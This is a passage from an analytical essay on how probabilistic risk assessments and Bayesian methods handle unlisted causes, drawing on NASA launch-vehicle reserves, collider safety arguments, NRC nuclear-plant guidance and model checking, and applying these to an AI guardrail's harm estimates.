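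The engineers formed their belief about the total risk before they saw the PRA, so that belief still has to be updated on the PRA's result. Everett and Dezfuli do this with a completeness factor, the fraction of the total risk that the PRA captures, which they give a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At that mean, the expected PRA result is about 0.09 if the total is 0.3 and 0.18 if the total is 0.6. The actual result was 0.1, so the update favours totals near 0.3. Solving their equations with these inputs gives a median of about 0.31 for the total.

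The updated total is thus almost the same as the prior, mainly because the prior and the completeness factor already agreed. With a completeness factor of 0.9, the same PRA result would have pointed to a total of 0.11. The right factor can't be determined from the PRA itself and has to come from experience with earlier PRAs. Everett and Dezfuli have a good answer to the objection that this is too subjective. They point out that an ordinary PRA also uses a completeness factor, set to 1, the most optimistic value available.

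Their reserve also changes with flight experience. The distribution for $P_U$ is close to a beta distribution with parameters 7.9 and 27, and each flight without a failure from an unknown cause adds one to the second parameter. After 20 such flights the mean falls from 0.23 to 0.14, and after 100 it falls to 0.06. The same flights hardly change an ordinary PRA, which has no term for unknown causes.

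### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some catastrophes have no failure record to start from, only an argument that they are very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

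Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, but one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total is

$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the report's own number smaller achieves very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at an Oxford conference about risks from fundamental physics, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Replacing 1 in a billion with that figure would lower the total by only 0.1%.

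Ord and colleagues estimate how often arguments are flawed, starting with retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are due to misconduct, but Ord and colleagues still treat the rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. For arithmetic errors, they look at hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong for about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time to check, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation.

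These are weak comparisons for a physics safety report that hundreds of specialists may have read, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may have lower error rates. But the figure doesn't need to be accurate, because even a flaw rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave the second term ten times as large as the report's estimate.

A flaw in this sense can be any serious mistake, and only some mistakes are omitted mechanisms. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a theory failure is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast it was losing heat. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

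They then apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. A 1999 analysis by Dar and colleagues put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. The main evidence was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

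The safety case did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly treat this as a warning about flawed arguments. But the conclusion still held after the correction, which bears on the other unknown in the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

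That number is the weak point of the method. Retraction rates don't help estimate it, and Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what it should be. The total depends on it as follows, with the other inputs kept the same as in their example.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
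| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

One objection is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel. As with Kaplan and Garrick's alternatives to reactors, a reserve affects a choice only if it differs between the options.

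The answer works for the collider because people had already described a possible danger, strangelets, and the second term covers the chance that the argument about them left something out. It is less clear how the answer applies to a mechanism nobody has described. The test of plausible mechanisms doesn't distinguish an action with an unknown danger from dropping a pencil. A new kind of action seems to deserve a larger reserve than a familiar one, but the formula doesn't determine how much larger.

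### The catch-all makes no predictions

So far the reserve has been for unlisted scenarios or flawed arguments. A Bayesian predictor would need one for unlisted theories, in the form of a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something other than the theories in the set. Adding it to the posterior average gives

$$P(H \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \tau) + P(\kappa \mid D)\,P(H \mid x, \kappa)$$

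where $\kappa$ is the catch-all. The highest estimate among the listed theories no longer limits the average, which is exactly what the reserve is for. But the new term contains two unfamiliar numbers, and Bayes' rule supplies neither of them without help.

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), the statistician George Barnard said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, so probabilities over a list should not add up to one. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", and that this works well enough if one honestly believes that "something else" is rather improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and nobody could give one. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, answered that posteriors are always conditional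 on the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if somebody proposes a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". That is reasonable in a science where a mistake today does little harm, but it is much less help to someone deciding whether to allow an action that could cause a disaster before anyone proposes the missing hypothesis.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls the probability of the data given the catch-all hypothesis totally intractable. The catch-all says that at least one of the theories nobody takes seriously yet is true, including theories nobody has conceived. Some of these theories would make the data certain, but that does not tell us how probable the data are under the catch-all as a whole. To work that out, one would have to guess the future history of science.

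*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who considers two hypotheses about a restaurant. If the kitchen follows the safety rules, each dish has a 1% chance of containing salmonella, and otherwise the chance is 20%. She tests five dishes and all five are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 3,000 under the second. She then realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, a possibility neither hypothesis covers.

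Suppose that before the tests she had given the catch-all a prior of 2% and each of the two hypotheses 49%. (These priors are not in the paper.) What she should now believe about the catch-all depends on how probable it made five positives:

| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 32, as for five fair coins | 80% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

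All three values are compatible with "something else". If she had thought of contaminated strips, she would have known to use 1, but then the hypothesis would have been on her list.

Salmon avoids the problem by comparing theories. The catch-all appears in the denominator of Bayes' rule for every theory, so dividing one theory's posterior by another's cancels it. Wenmackers and Romeijn likewise find that after the tests, the inspector should think the second hypothesis more than three million times as probable as the first, whatever the catch-all predicts. Such a ratio may be enough for choosing between theories, but a guardrail needs the probability of harm itself. The ratio doesn't provide that, because both of the inspector's hypotheses may be wrong even though one is far more probable than the other.

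Salmon reports that the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended a fairly high prior for the catch-all, because the history of science has many cases in which nobody had yet conceived the theory that eventually won. But Wenmackers and Romeijn note that in 1970 Shimony suggested giving it no numerical weight. The two recommendations are compatible if "fairly high" is only a warning against overconfidence, but a guardrail needs a number to compare with a threshold.

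Even a reserve that starts at a sensible size can become wrong after a new cause is discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Before the discovery, the catch-all hypothesis was that some unknown disease was causing the patient's symptoms. The discovery splits it into the new disease and a smaller catch-all. If the new disease's probability comes out of the reserve, each discovery leaves less for the next. The Good-Turing estimate can instead rise after a discovery. If the 21st incident also has a new cause, the estimate goes from 6 in 20 to 7 in 21, or 33%. When an accident reveals the new cause, an increase is more believable than a decrease, because one surprise is some evidence that there are more.

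### Choosing a reference class

Defenders of the reserve can accept much of what Salmon says. They need the catch-all to predict only how often the system will fail for reasons outside the analysis, not the result of every experiment. They can estimate that rate from a reference class of similar past cases, as Everett and Dezfuli do for launch vehicles. The category "failures from unlisted causes" has a definite likelihood for a record of launches, because each launch either fails in that way or does not. The reserve can then shrink after flights without such failures and grow when one occurs, even if nobody knows what other results the unlisted causes would produce.

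This reply is sound for launch vehicles because there have been many of them, their failures are frequent enough to count, and each new design resembles the last. Everett and Dezfuli rely on this resemblance when they say that most engineered systems evolve gradually. Their further claim, that anyone with no belief about the total failure rate has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes, is too strong. Someone who doesn't know how often such systems fail can still have good reason to think a list of causes is incomplete, for example because its authors wrote it in a week.

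For a system without precedent, the estimated chance of catastrophe depends largely on the choice of reference class. One example is a collider that will reach energies no earlier machine has reached. If the class is earlier colliders, and there have been 50 of them (an invented number) without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster is about 6%, which is too high to be useful. If the class is scientific arguments, retraction rates give the chance of a flaw but not the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. If the class is cosmic-ray collisions, there have been so many that the bound is tiny. But a strangelet from a cosmic ray would be moving fast, while one from a collider could be slow and so more likely to react with ordinary matter. Deciding whether the two belong in the same class therefore relies on the physicists' argument, and the reserve was supposed to cover the possibility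 that this argument is wrong.

A reserve for unlisted theories has the same difficulty. In *Vindication*, Shimony doubts that anyone could, without enormous extrapolation, count how often scientists' best theories have failed to come close to the truth and use that rate to set the catch-all's prior. Most scientific theories are general claims that go beyond any finite body of data, so nobody has a list of past theories marked true or false from which to calculate a rate.

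An uninformative prior, which Everett and Dezfuli suggest using when there is nothing better, doesn't help much either. A uniform prior puts the chance of failure on the first trial at one half. Nobody believes a collider has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth, or would switch on a machine that did. A prior that gives a more believable figure has to be based on other information or assumptions.

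One can still run the calculation backwards, starting from an acceptable level of risk. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider, which opened in 2008 amid fears that it might create a black hole. They suppose, for illustration, that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from operating it. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the second term of the formula, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs, must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

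The collider's defenders could meet this demand partly by adding arguments. In their 2008 safety analysis, Steven Giddings and Mangano first argue that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If that is wrong, they argue, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If both points are wrong, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But these three share a good deal of physics, so a single error could undermine more than one of them, and multiplying the probabilities would overstate the protection.

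The same calculation applies to a guardrail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it limits the risk of harm to 1 in 100,000, and that its theories omit something relevant to one new kind of action in 100. Even if its theories put the risk at zero, a new kind of action is within the limit only if such an omission leads to harm less than once in 1,000 times. Somebody would have to justify that figure without any record of outcomes, because no agent has taken such actions before.

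## The case for safety margins instead of a number

Setting a reserve for unlisted causes requires an estimate of how much harm they will do, and nobody has a good one for a new kind of system. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires plant owners to analyse the omissions they know about. For the rest, it requires no estimate of harm and relies on the plant's design and the owner's monitoring.

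### Five principles

This position comes from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to the terms of a plant's licence. An owner might want to test a pump less often, for example. Drouin and colleagues apply the guide's five principles to any decision that uses a PRA:

1. The plant still meets current regulations.
2. It keeps its defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster.
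3. It keeps its safety margins, the gaps between what equipment can withstand and what engineers expect it to face.
4. Any increase in risk is acceptable.
5. The owner monitors performance afterwards.

The PRA estimates the increase in risk. Drouin and colleagues rely on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to deal with failure mechanisms that nobody knows about.

In December 2007, members and consultants of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) questioned Mary Drouin and her co-author Gareth Parry about a draft of the guidance (NRC, *ACRS Subcommittee on Reliability and Probabilisitic Risk Assessment Meeting*, 2007). Parry told them that a PRA supplies only part of the information behind a decision, because "we're not risk-based". A guardrail that allows or blocks each action according to its estimated probability of harm would be risk-based in his sense. A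 strict threshold would provide some margin, but any further layers of protection would have to come from outside the guardrail.

### Omissions that analysts can name

Drouin and colleagues' procedure for known omissions, Stage C, applies when the PRA lacks something required for the decision. The owner can avoid Stage C by extending the PRA or narrowing the request. For instance, if the PRA does not cover accidents during shutdown, the owner can leave unchanged all the equipment that would matter in such an accident, so that the risk during shutdown stays the same. Otherwise, the owner must screen out the missing item, which means showing that it is too small to affect the decision.

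Analysts first screen events qualitatively. For example, they can ignore avalanches at a plant in the desert. They can also exclude an event that would neither force the plant to shut down nor damage anything needed to respond to an accident. They must justify each exclusion separately for each way of running the plant, because an event that is harmless at full power may not be harmless during shutdown. They should also walk through the plant to check their reasoning, because they are more likely to consider flooding if they have seen that the generators are downstairs.

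Analysts may not drop a hazard just because the plant meets the design rules for it. Drouin and colleagues point out that the hazard could still turn out to cause too much core damage when someone does the calculation. The regulator therefore does not accept a design margin as proof that a known omission is small, but it does rely on margins for unknown omissions.

If words are not enough, the analysts turn to quantitative screening, which can be more or less pessimistic. A bounding analysis assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. For a fire, it might assume that every fire in a room destroys everything there and that nobody puts it out. A conservative analysis is less extreme but still overestimates the risk, and a realistic one uses best estimates. The analysts can start with the crudest and refine it only if the item fails to pass. These are some of the criteria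 that Drouin and colleagues give as examples:

| Missing item | Analysts may drop it if |
|---|---|
| Any initiating event | It happens less than once in 100 million years |
| An initiating event that cannot damage the core directly or open a path out of the containment building | It happens less than once in 10 million years, and its frequency is below 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events |
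| An initiating event that damages the core only if two separate sets of safety equipment also fail | It happens less than once in a million years, and its frequency is below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events |
| An external hazard, such as flooding | A conservative estimate puts core damage from the design-basis hazard below once in a million years |

The criteria for initiating events allow a higher frequency when more protection remains between the event and a release, so defence in depth already has some influence on the numbers.

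The limit for external hazards can be applied to the flood that fills the generators' basement. Suppose that this flood, which comes once in 10,000 years, is the design-basis flood, the largest one the designers had to consider. A bounding analysis assumes that every such flood damages the core:

$$0.0001 \times 1 = 10^{-4} \text{ per year}$$

That is 100 times the limit of $10^{-6}$. Even the earlier figure of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is 50 times the limit, so the flood has to stay in the analysis.

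At another plant, a flood of this kind might come once in two million years. The bounding estimate is then $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half the limit, and nobody needs to study what the water would do to the generators. But the analysts must still check smaller floods. Suppose that a once-in-a-century flood blocks the intake for cooling water, and that one such flood in 1,000 leads to core damage. The risk is $0.01 \times 0.001 = 10^{-5}$ per year, ten times the limit, and the analysts cannot screen out flooding after all. (The limit is the NRC's and the flood frequencies are invented.)

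Drouin and colleagues say each accident sequence that analysts drop should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all of them together less than 5%. They limit the total because small omissions can add up, and because an owner could divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below 1%. For example, an 18% contributor split into 20 equal pieces would pass the first limit at 0.9% each, but together the pieces would exceed the 5% limit.

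If the NRC has endorsed a technical standard for modelling an item that does not pass, and the item matters to the decision, the owner must extend the PRA or narrow the request. If there is no such standard, the owner can submit the conservative estimate for the reviewers to consider. The reviewers want a more convincing argument when the calculated risk is already close to the acceptable limit.

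According to the NRC transcript, Thomas Kress, a consultant to the committee, asked in 2007 how far to move the mean core damage frequency to allow for earthquakes, fires and shutdown when a PRA omits them. Parry replied that without an analysis "you can't say anything about it". Kress pointed out that people had estimated these risks for other plants. Drouin answered that such information could help bound the missing risk but could not show how the mean would change.

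Kress proposed a reserve based on a reference class, and the refusal seems too strict. If 20 similar plants have fire studies, their results are some evidence about the next plant. But a bound is often enough for a decision, and it does not require arguing that the plants are alike in every relevant way.

### The limits of a worst case

A bounding analysis uses the worst credible outcome among those already known. Drouin and colleagues call an outcome credible if the relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. In their example, an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across is not bounding, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. A reviewer who knows about pipes can spot that gap, but no reviewer can spot the omission of an outcome that no expert has imagined. A bound therefore has the same weakness as a cautious guardrail based on the most alarming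 theory on a shortlist.

A screening argument can also stop being sound. Analysts might ignore tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but that reasoning fails if workers temporarily move a barrier.

In one place, the guidance does set aside some probability for causes outside the analysis. Suppose an accident requires three human errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying them gives one in a billion. Following an earlier NRC document, Drouin and colleagues suggest that analysts who want to drop such a sequence should not put the joint probability below 1 in 100,000 unless they have studied in detail how the errors depend on each other. This floor, 10,000 times higher than the multiplied estimate, allows for connections that the analysis may not include, such as an operator falling ill during the accident.

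### How a barrier can stop an accident nobody thought of

A containment building, the strong, sealed structure around a reactor, holds back radioactive gas in the same way whether the core melted because of a flood, a faulty valve or something nobody has considered. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has to list causes one by one, but a barrier can protect against causes missing from the list because many different causes lead to the same hazard.

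Suppose that unlisted causes damage the core with a frequency $f$, and that the containment fails in a fraction $c$ of those accidents. The frequency of a release from unlisted causes is then

$$f \times c$$

If $c$ is 0.1, the building prevents nine out of ten releases, even if nobody knows $f$ or any of the causes. This is an advantage over a reserve, which makes the estimate more realistic but doesn't make the plant safer.

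However, $c$ depends on the cause. With $f$ at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per year and $c$ at 0.1, a release happens about once in 200,000 years. Now suppose that the cause is a flood that also cuts the power to the equipment that cools the containment, so that the building fails in 80% of these accidents. The frequency of a release rises to once in 25,000 years, and the containment has prevented only one release in five. (These numbers are invented.)

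If the worst accident in the calculations raises the pressure inside a building to 3 atmospheres, and the building can withstand 6, it has a safety margin of 3 atmospheres. It will survive any accident that keeps the pressure below 6, including accidents the engineers missed and ones whose pressure they miscalculated.

Jack Sieber, a member of the committee, said in 2007 that long before PRA became useful, engineers added margin because they did not know whether they had solved the problem correctly, and defence in depth because they did not know whether they had characterised the problem properly or "even addressed the problem at all". On his account, safety margins mainly address parameter and model uncertainty, while defence in depth addresses missing causes. Drouin and colleagues separate the two less clearly, and in one passage they give only safety margins as an example of how to deal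 with unknown causes.

### What the reviewers check

The same passage refers to the guidance's chapter on how NRC staff review a request, but that chapter contains no test for whether a plant has enough margin or enough layers of protection. It covers screening, the uncertainties in the PRA, the comparison with the limits on acceptable risk, and monitoring, and it leaves other parts of the review to other NRC documents. Drouin had told the committee that the project was deliberately limited to uncertainty within the PRA.

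How closely the reviewers look depends on the calculated risk:

| Calculated risk | How the reviewers respond |
|---|---|
| About a tenth of the limit or less | They generally do not audit the PRA |
| Within a factor of ten of the limit, but not near it | They look harder at problems found by peer reviewers, and an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly below or above the limit | They expect compensatory measures and will probably audit the PRA |
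| Clearly above the limit | They usually reject the request, unless it reduces the plant's overall risk |

Compensatory measures are extra precautions that offset a risk. George Apostolakis, who chaired the 2007 meeting, remarked that anyone who requires them is already relying on defence in depth. The staff therefore consider defence in depth in this part of the review, but mainly when the calculated risk is high.

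This is a weakness if the PRA has left something out, because the omission lowers the calculated risk. Suppose the limit is $10^{-5}$ per year and the PRA gives $10^{-6}$. The request gets the lightest review, even if a flood that nobody studied adds $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and raises the true risk to about five times the limit.

Monitoring applies at every level of calculated risk. The reviewers check that the owner will measure the right things, set reasonable limits and notice promptly if performance gets worse. This works well for a pump that starts less reliably each year, whatever the reason, but less well for a sudden, rare event. If a hidden mechanism occurs at each plant once in 10,000 years on average, there is about a 90% chance that ten years of monitoring at 100 plants would record no cases. Monitoring could still reveal early signs, such as water on the basement floor, but somebody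 would have to recognise what they meant.

### Unexpected loads and shared causes

Engineers size a safety margin for the loads they have imagined. A reactor building that can withstand a slow rise in pressure to 6 atmospheres may not withstand a brief explosion, and strong walls do not help if molten fuel melts through the floor.

Experts now know about both dangers. In 2012 the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, held a workshop on uncertainty in PRAs. Their *Joint Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Electric Power Research Institute Workshop* (2012) reports that specialists gave a high ranking to uncertainties about sudden loads on the containment, burning hydrogen, and molten fuel on concrete, and classed all three as model uncertainties.

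The workshop raised 133 issues, and the report examines 78 of them in detail. Only six of the 78 come under completeness uncertainty, and none concerns earthquakes. The participants could list only the omissions they knew about, so the short list may mean that the models are nearly complete or that the participants missed the same causes as the people who built them.

The regulator replies that no single margin has to hold, because other layers of protection back it up. But one unforeseen cause can defeat several layers, as has happened in past accidents. Drouin and colleagues tell analysts to consider similar components that an earthquake might break together, equipment shared between safety systems, and anything that could open a path around the containment. These instructions help analysts find familiar kinds of shared causes. Layers protect better against unfamiliar ones if they differ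 from each other. A generator on the roof and one in the basement have fewer ways to fail together than two in the basement, although an unknown cause could still stop both.

### How much margin is enough

Graham Wallis, another consultant, complained in 2007 that the draft listed defence in depth and safety margins as principles but never connected them with the uncertainties in the PRA. He thought they must be connected, because engineers use margins to allow for uncertainty. He said that in mechanical engineering, a statistical study of the uncertainties can show how large a safety factor to use.

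According to the NRC transcript, Wallis suggested a way of doing this for reactors. If the mean core damage frequency were $10^{-6}$ per year and the 95th percentile were $10^{-5}$, the regulator could require the 95th percentile to meet the limit, and the distance between the two figures would measure the margin. Parry agreed this was possible but said the NRC's criteria were not set up that way. His main answer was that plants need defence in depth and safety margins because of "the things that we really don't know about", and that such things cannot be in the PRA.

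Parry was right about unknown causes. Suppose the analysts left out the flood in the basement. Its frequency of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ per year is five times the 95th percentile in Wallis's example, and Wallis's rule would not have allowed for it. But Parry did not say in his answer how large a margin should be. Sieber, who had defended the older methods, admitted that he did not know what effect a margin had when engineers set it without probabilities.

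Apostolakis noted that a PRA can show the value of redundancy, such as having three pumps when one is enough, but does not include margins. He had urged the NRC's staff to quantify them. Parry said this is hard because components in a PRA either work or fail, so a pump that can deliver twice the necessary flow counts the same as one that can barely deliver enough. Dennis Bley, another member, thought a PRA could still help, because analysts have to decide how many pumps are enough, and the studies behind that decision contain information about margins. Drouin replied that this was outside the scope of the work, though her team could consider adding it.

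Plant owners often use PRAs to argue for smaller safety margins. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged the use of PRA partly "to reduce unnecessary conservatism" in its rules. A low calculated risk can make a precaution look unnecessary when it actually protects against a cause that the PRA omits. The NRC does not accept a low number alone, and a proposed change must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins. This should prevent an owner from using a PRA to justify removing a whole layer of protection. It helps less when an owner asks to make one layer slightly thinner, because somebody must still judge whether the remaining margin is enough.

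Wallis also said that, given all the uncertainties in a PRA, he would want a factor of 10 before he believed that one thing was safer than another. The NRC's 2017 guidance uses a similar factor, giving a request the lightest review if the calculated risk is about a tenth of the limit or less. If the calculated risk is exactly a tenth of the limit, omitted causes can add up to nine times that amount before the true risk exceeds the limit.

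In Everett and Dezfuli's terms, this requires a completeness factor of at least 0.1, and their illustration used 0.3. Drouin and colleagues do not justify the factor of ten this way. On this reading, though, the numerical margin also allows for unlisted causes, and whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how much risk earlier analyses left out.

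## The case for testing the model and weakening its claims

The NRC adds precautions to a risk estimate but doesn't change the calculation. Many statisticians would change it, because they assume that nobody's hypothesis space contains the true theory. Some test a model against the data and revise it when it fails, while others keep the model and draw weaker conclusions from it. To help a guardrail handle missing causes, either approach would have to raise the estimated probability of harm even when the harmful mechanism appears in neither the data nor any hypothesis.

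### Rejecting every hypothesis at once

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, draw mostly on social science, where they say everyone agrees that all the models are false. However many models they think of, there are always others they have not thought of and cannot dismiss. A textbook Bayesian reasoner, by contrast, starts out certain that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly right, and no data can lower all of their probabilities at once.

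Like Salmon, Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a "none of the above" hypothesis solves this. They write that even if somebody could calculate how well it predicts the data, including it would substantially change the other posteriors. They prefer to fit a model with Bayes' rule and then test it directly against the data, which doesn't require a rival model. Similarly, physicists around 1900 knew from evidence such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect that Newtonian physics had serious problems, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

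### A posterior predictive check

The usual test is a posterior predictive check, which works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random, with the posterior probabilities as the chances.
2. Use it to simulate a dataset of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Choose some feature $T$ of the data, and see how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data:

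$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the real data and $y^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated dataset. A very low value means the fitted model would hardly ever produce data like $y$.

For the machine that caused one harm in 1,000 operations, hypothesis A put the rate at 1 in 1,000,000 and B put it at 1 in 100,000. The posterior gave B 91% and did not indicate a problem with either hypothesis. But when $T$ is the number of harms, only about 0.9% of the simulated records contain any harm. The real record contains one, so the check gives the analysts good reason to doubt both hypotheses.

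Gelman and Shalizi describe a case from Gelman's research on redrawing electoral districts in American states. The first model assumed that redrawing shifted the bias towards one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data against the fitted model showed that this was wrong. In a revised model, the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias, whichever party had benefited from it. No hypothesis in the first model described that effect, and the researchers found it only because they had looked at the misfit.

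A check can detect only the kinds of misfit that its chosen feature reflects, as *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), which uses global temperatures as its example, suggests features such as the highest value in the record. Suppose the machine that causes harm only in wet weather has caused ten harms in 10,000 operations, all among the 100 wet ones. A model with a single harm rate of 1 in 1,000 reproduces the total of ten, so it passes a check on the total. It fails badly on the number of harms in wet operations, where the simulations average 0.1 and the real number is ten. Somebody has to suspect that the weather matters to run that second check, but this is still easier than working out what the rain does to the machine.

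A failed check doesn't change the harm estimate. The average for the machine stays at 9.2 in a million until somebody writes a better hypothesis, and *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check may give little guidance on how to write one. A guardrail's operators could still decide in advance to stop the agent whenever a check fails, which would be a sensible precaution if the first harms are small.

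### Mechanisms that have left no trace

If the machine has caused no harm in 1,000 operations, nearly all the simulated records also show no harm, and the model passes. At the true rate of 1 in 1,000, the machine has a 37% chance of producing such a record. Rarer causes are harder to detect. If a flood reaches the generators once in 10,000 years, 200 years of records have a 98% chance of containing no such flood, and a model without floods then fits them well.

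Gelman and Shalizi use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severity to judge how much evidence a passed test provides. A test is severe if it would probably have detected the error had there been one. The check on 200 years of records had at most a 2% chance of detecting the missing flood, so passing it is almost no evidence that floods are harmless. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about computer simulations of physical processes. Predictive checks are one of the few diagnostics that can reveal a faulty simulator, but passing them is not enough to validate it.

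Statisticians who favour testing can reply that no other method does better with data alone. Gelman and Shalizi argue that past observations never support a conclusion about unobserved cases without an assumption that connects the two. A few samples are enough to establish the melting point of bismuth, but only because chemists know that pure elements are uniform. The reply is fair, but it means that any protection against an unseen mechanism comes from such background knowledge, not the test.

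### Giving the data less weight

One way to claim less is to let the data count for less. Tempered updating raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary updating, and with $\eta = 0$ the posterior stays equal to the prior. In Yang and Zhu's coin example, 506 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin gave a 99% posterior to the wrong theory that heads come up 60% of the time. With $\eta = 0.4$ the posterior falls to 87%, which is still too confident.

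The regression experiments by Grünwald and van Ommen show what tempering can achieve. Each simulated data point has an independent 50% chance of being all zeros, inputs and output alike. Otherwise, its inputs are random and its output depends on the first four of them, plus noise. The analyst compares linear models that use between 0 and 50 of the inputs and assume the same amount of noise at every point. That assumption is false, because the zero points have no noise. But one of the models uses exactly the right four inputs, and the zero points fit it exactly, so one might expect them to do no harm.

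In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, averaged over 30 runs, the squared error of ordinary Bayesian prediction was about three times that of the best model in the set until there were about 100 data points. The predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. When up to 100 inputs were allowed instead of 50, the predictions took much longer to recover. When the data fitted the noise assumption, the extra models made no difference.

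Broadening the hypothesis space may not solve misspecification, because the added hypotheses can make predictions worse if the broader space still lacks the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data to cause problems, and they say further study is needed to learn whether similar problems occur with real data.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate $\eta$ from the data. It tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well individual hypotheses, drawn from the tempered posterior so far, would have predicted the next point. It picks the value with the best total score. Ordinary Bayesian methods score the average prediction instead, and several bad hypotheses can produce a good average by compensating for each other's errors. In a simpler version of the experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a learning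 rate of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points contain little information.

Tempering does not help with the machine. Setting $\eta$ to 0.4 lowers the average after one harm in 1,000 operations from 9.2 to 7.4 in a million, which is further from the true rate. Tempering discounts all the data, including the harm, which was the best evidence the analysts had.

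Hypothesis C had the true harm rate but was slightly wrong about routine readings, and after 100,000 operations the odds favored B over C by more than $10^{60}$ to one. Tempering could in principle restore weight to an alarming hypothesis that the data had penalized too heavily, but a learning rate of 0.4 only reduces these odds to about $10^{24}$ to one, so C still has almost no influence on the average.

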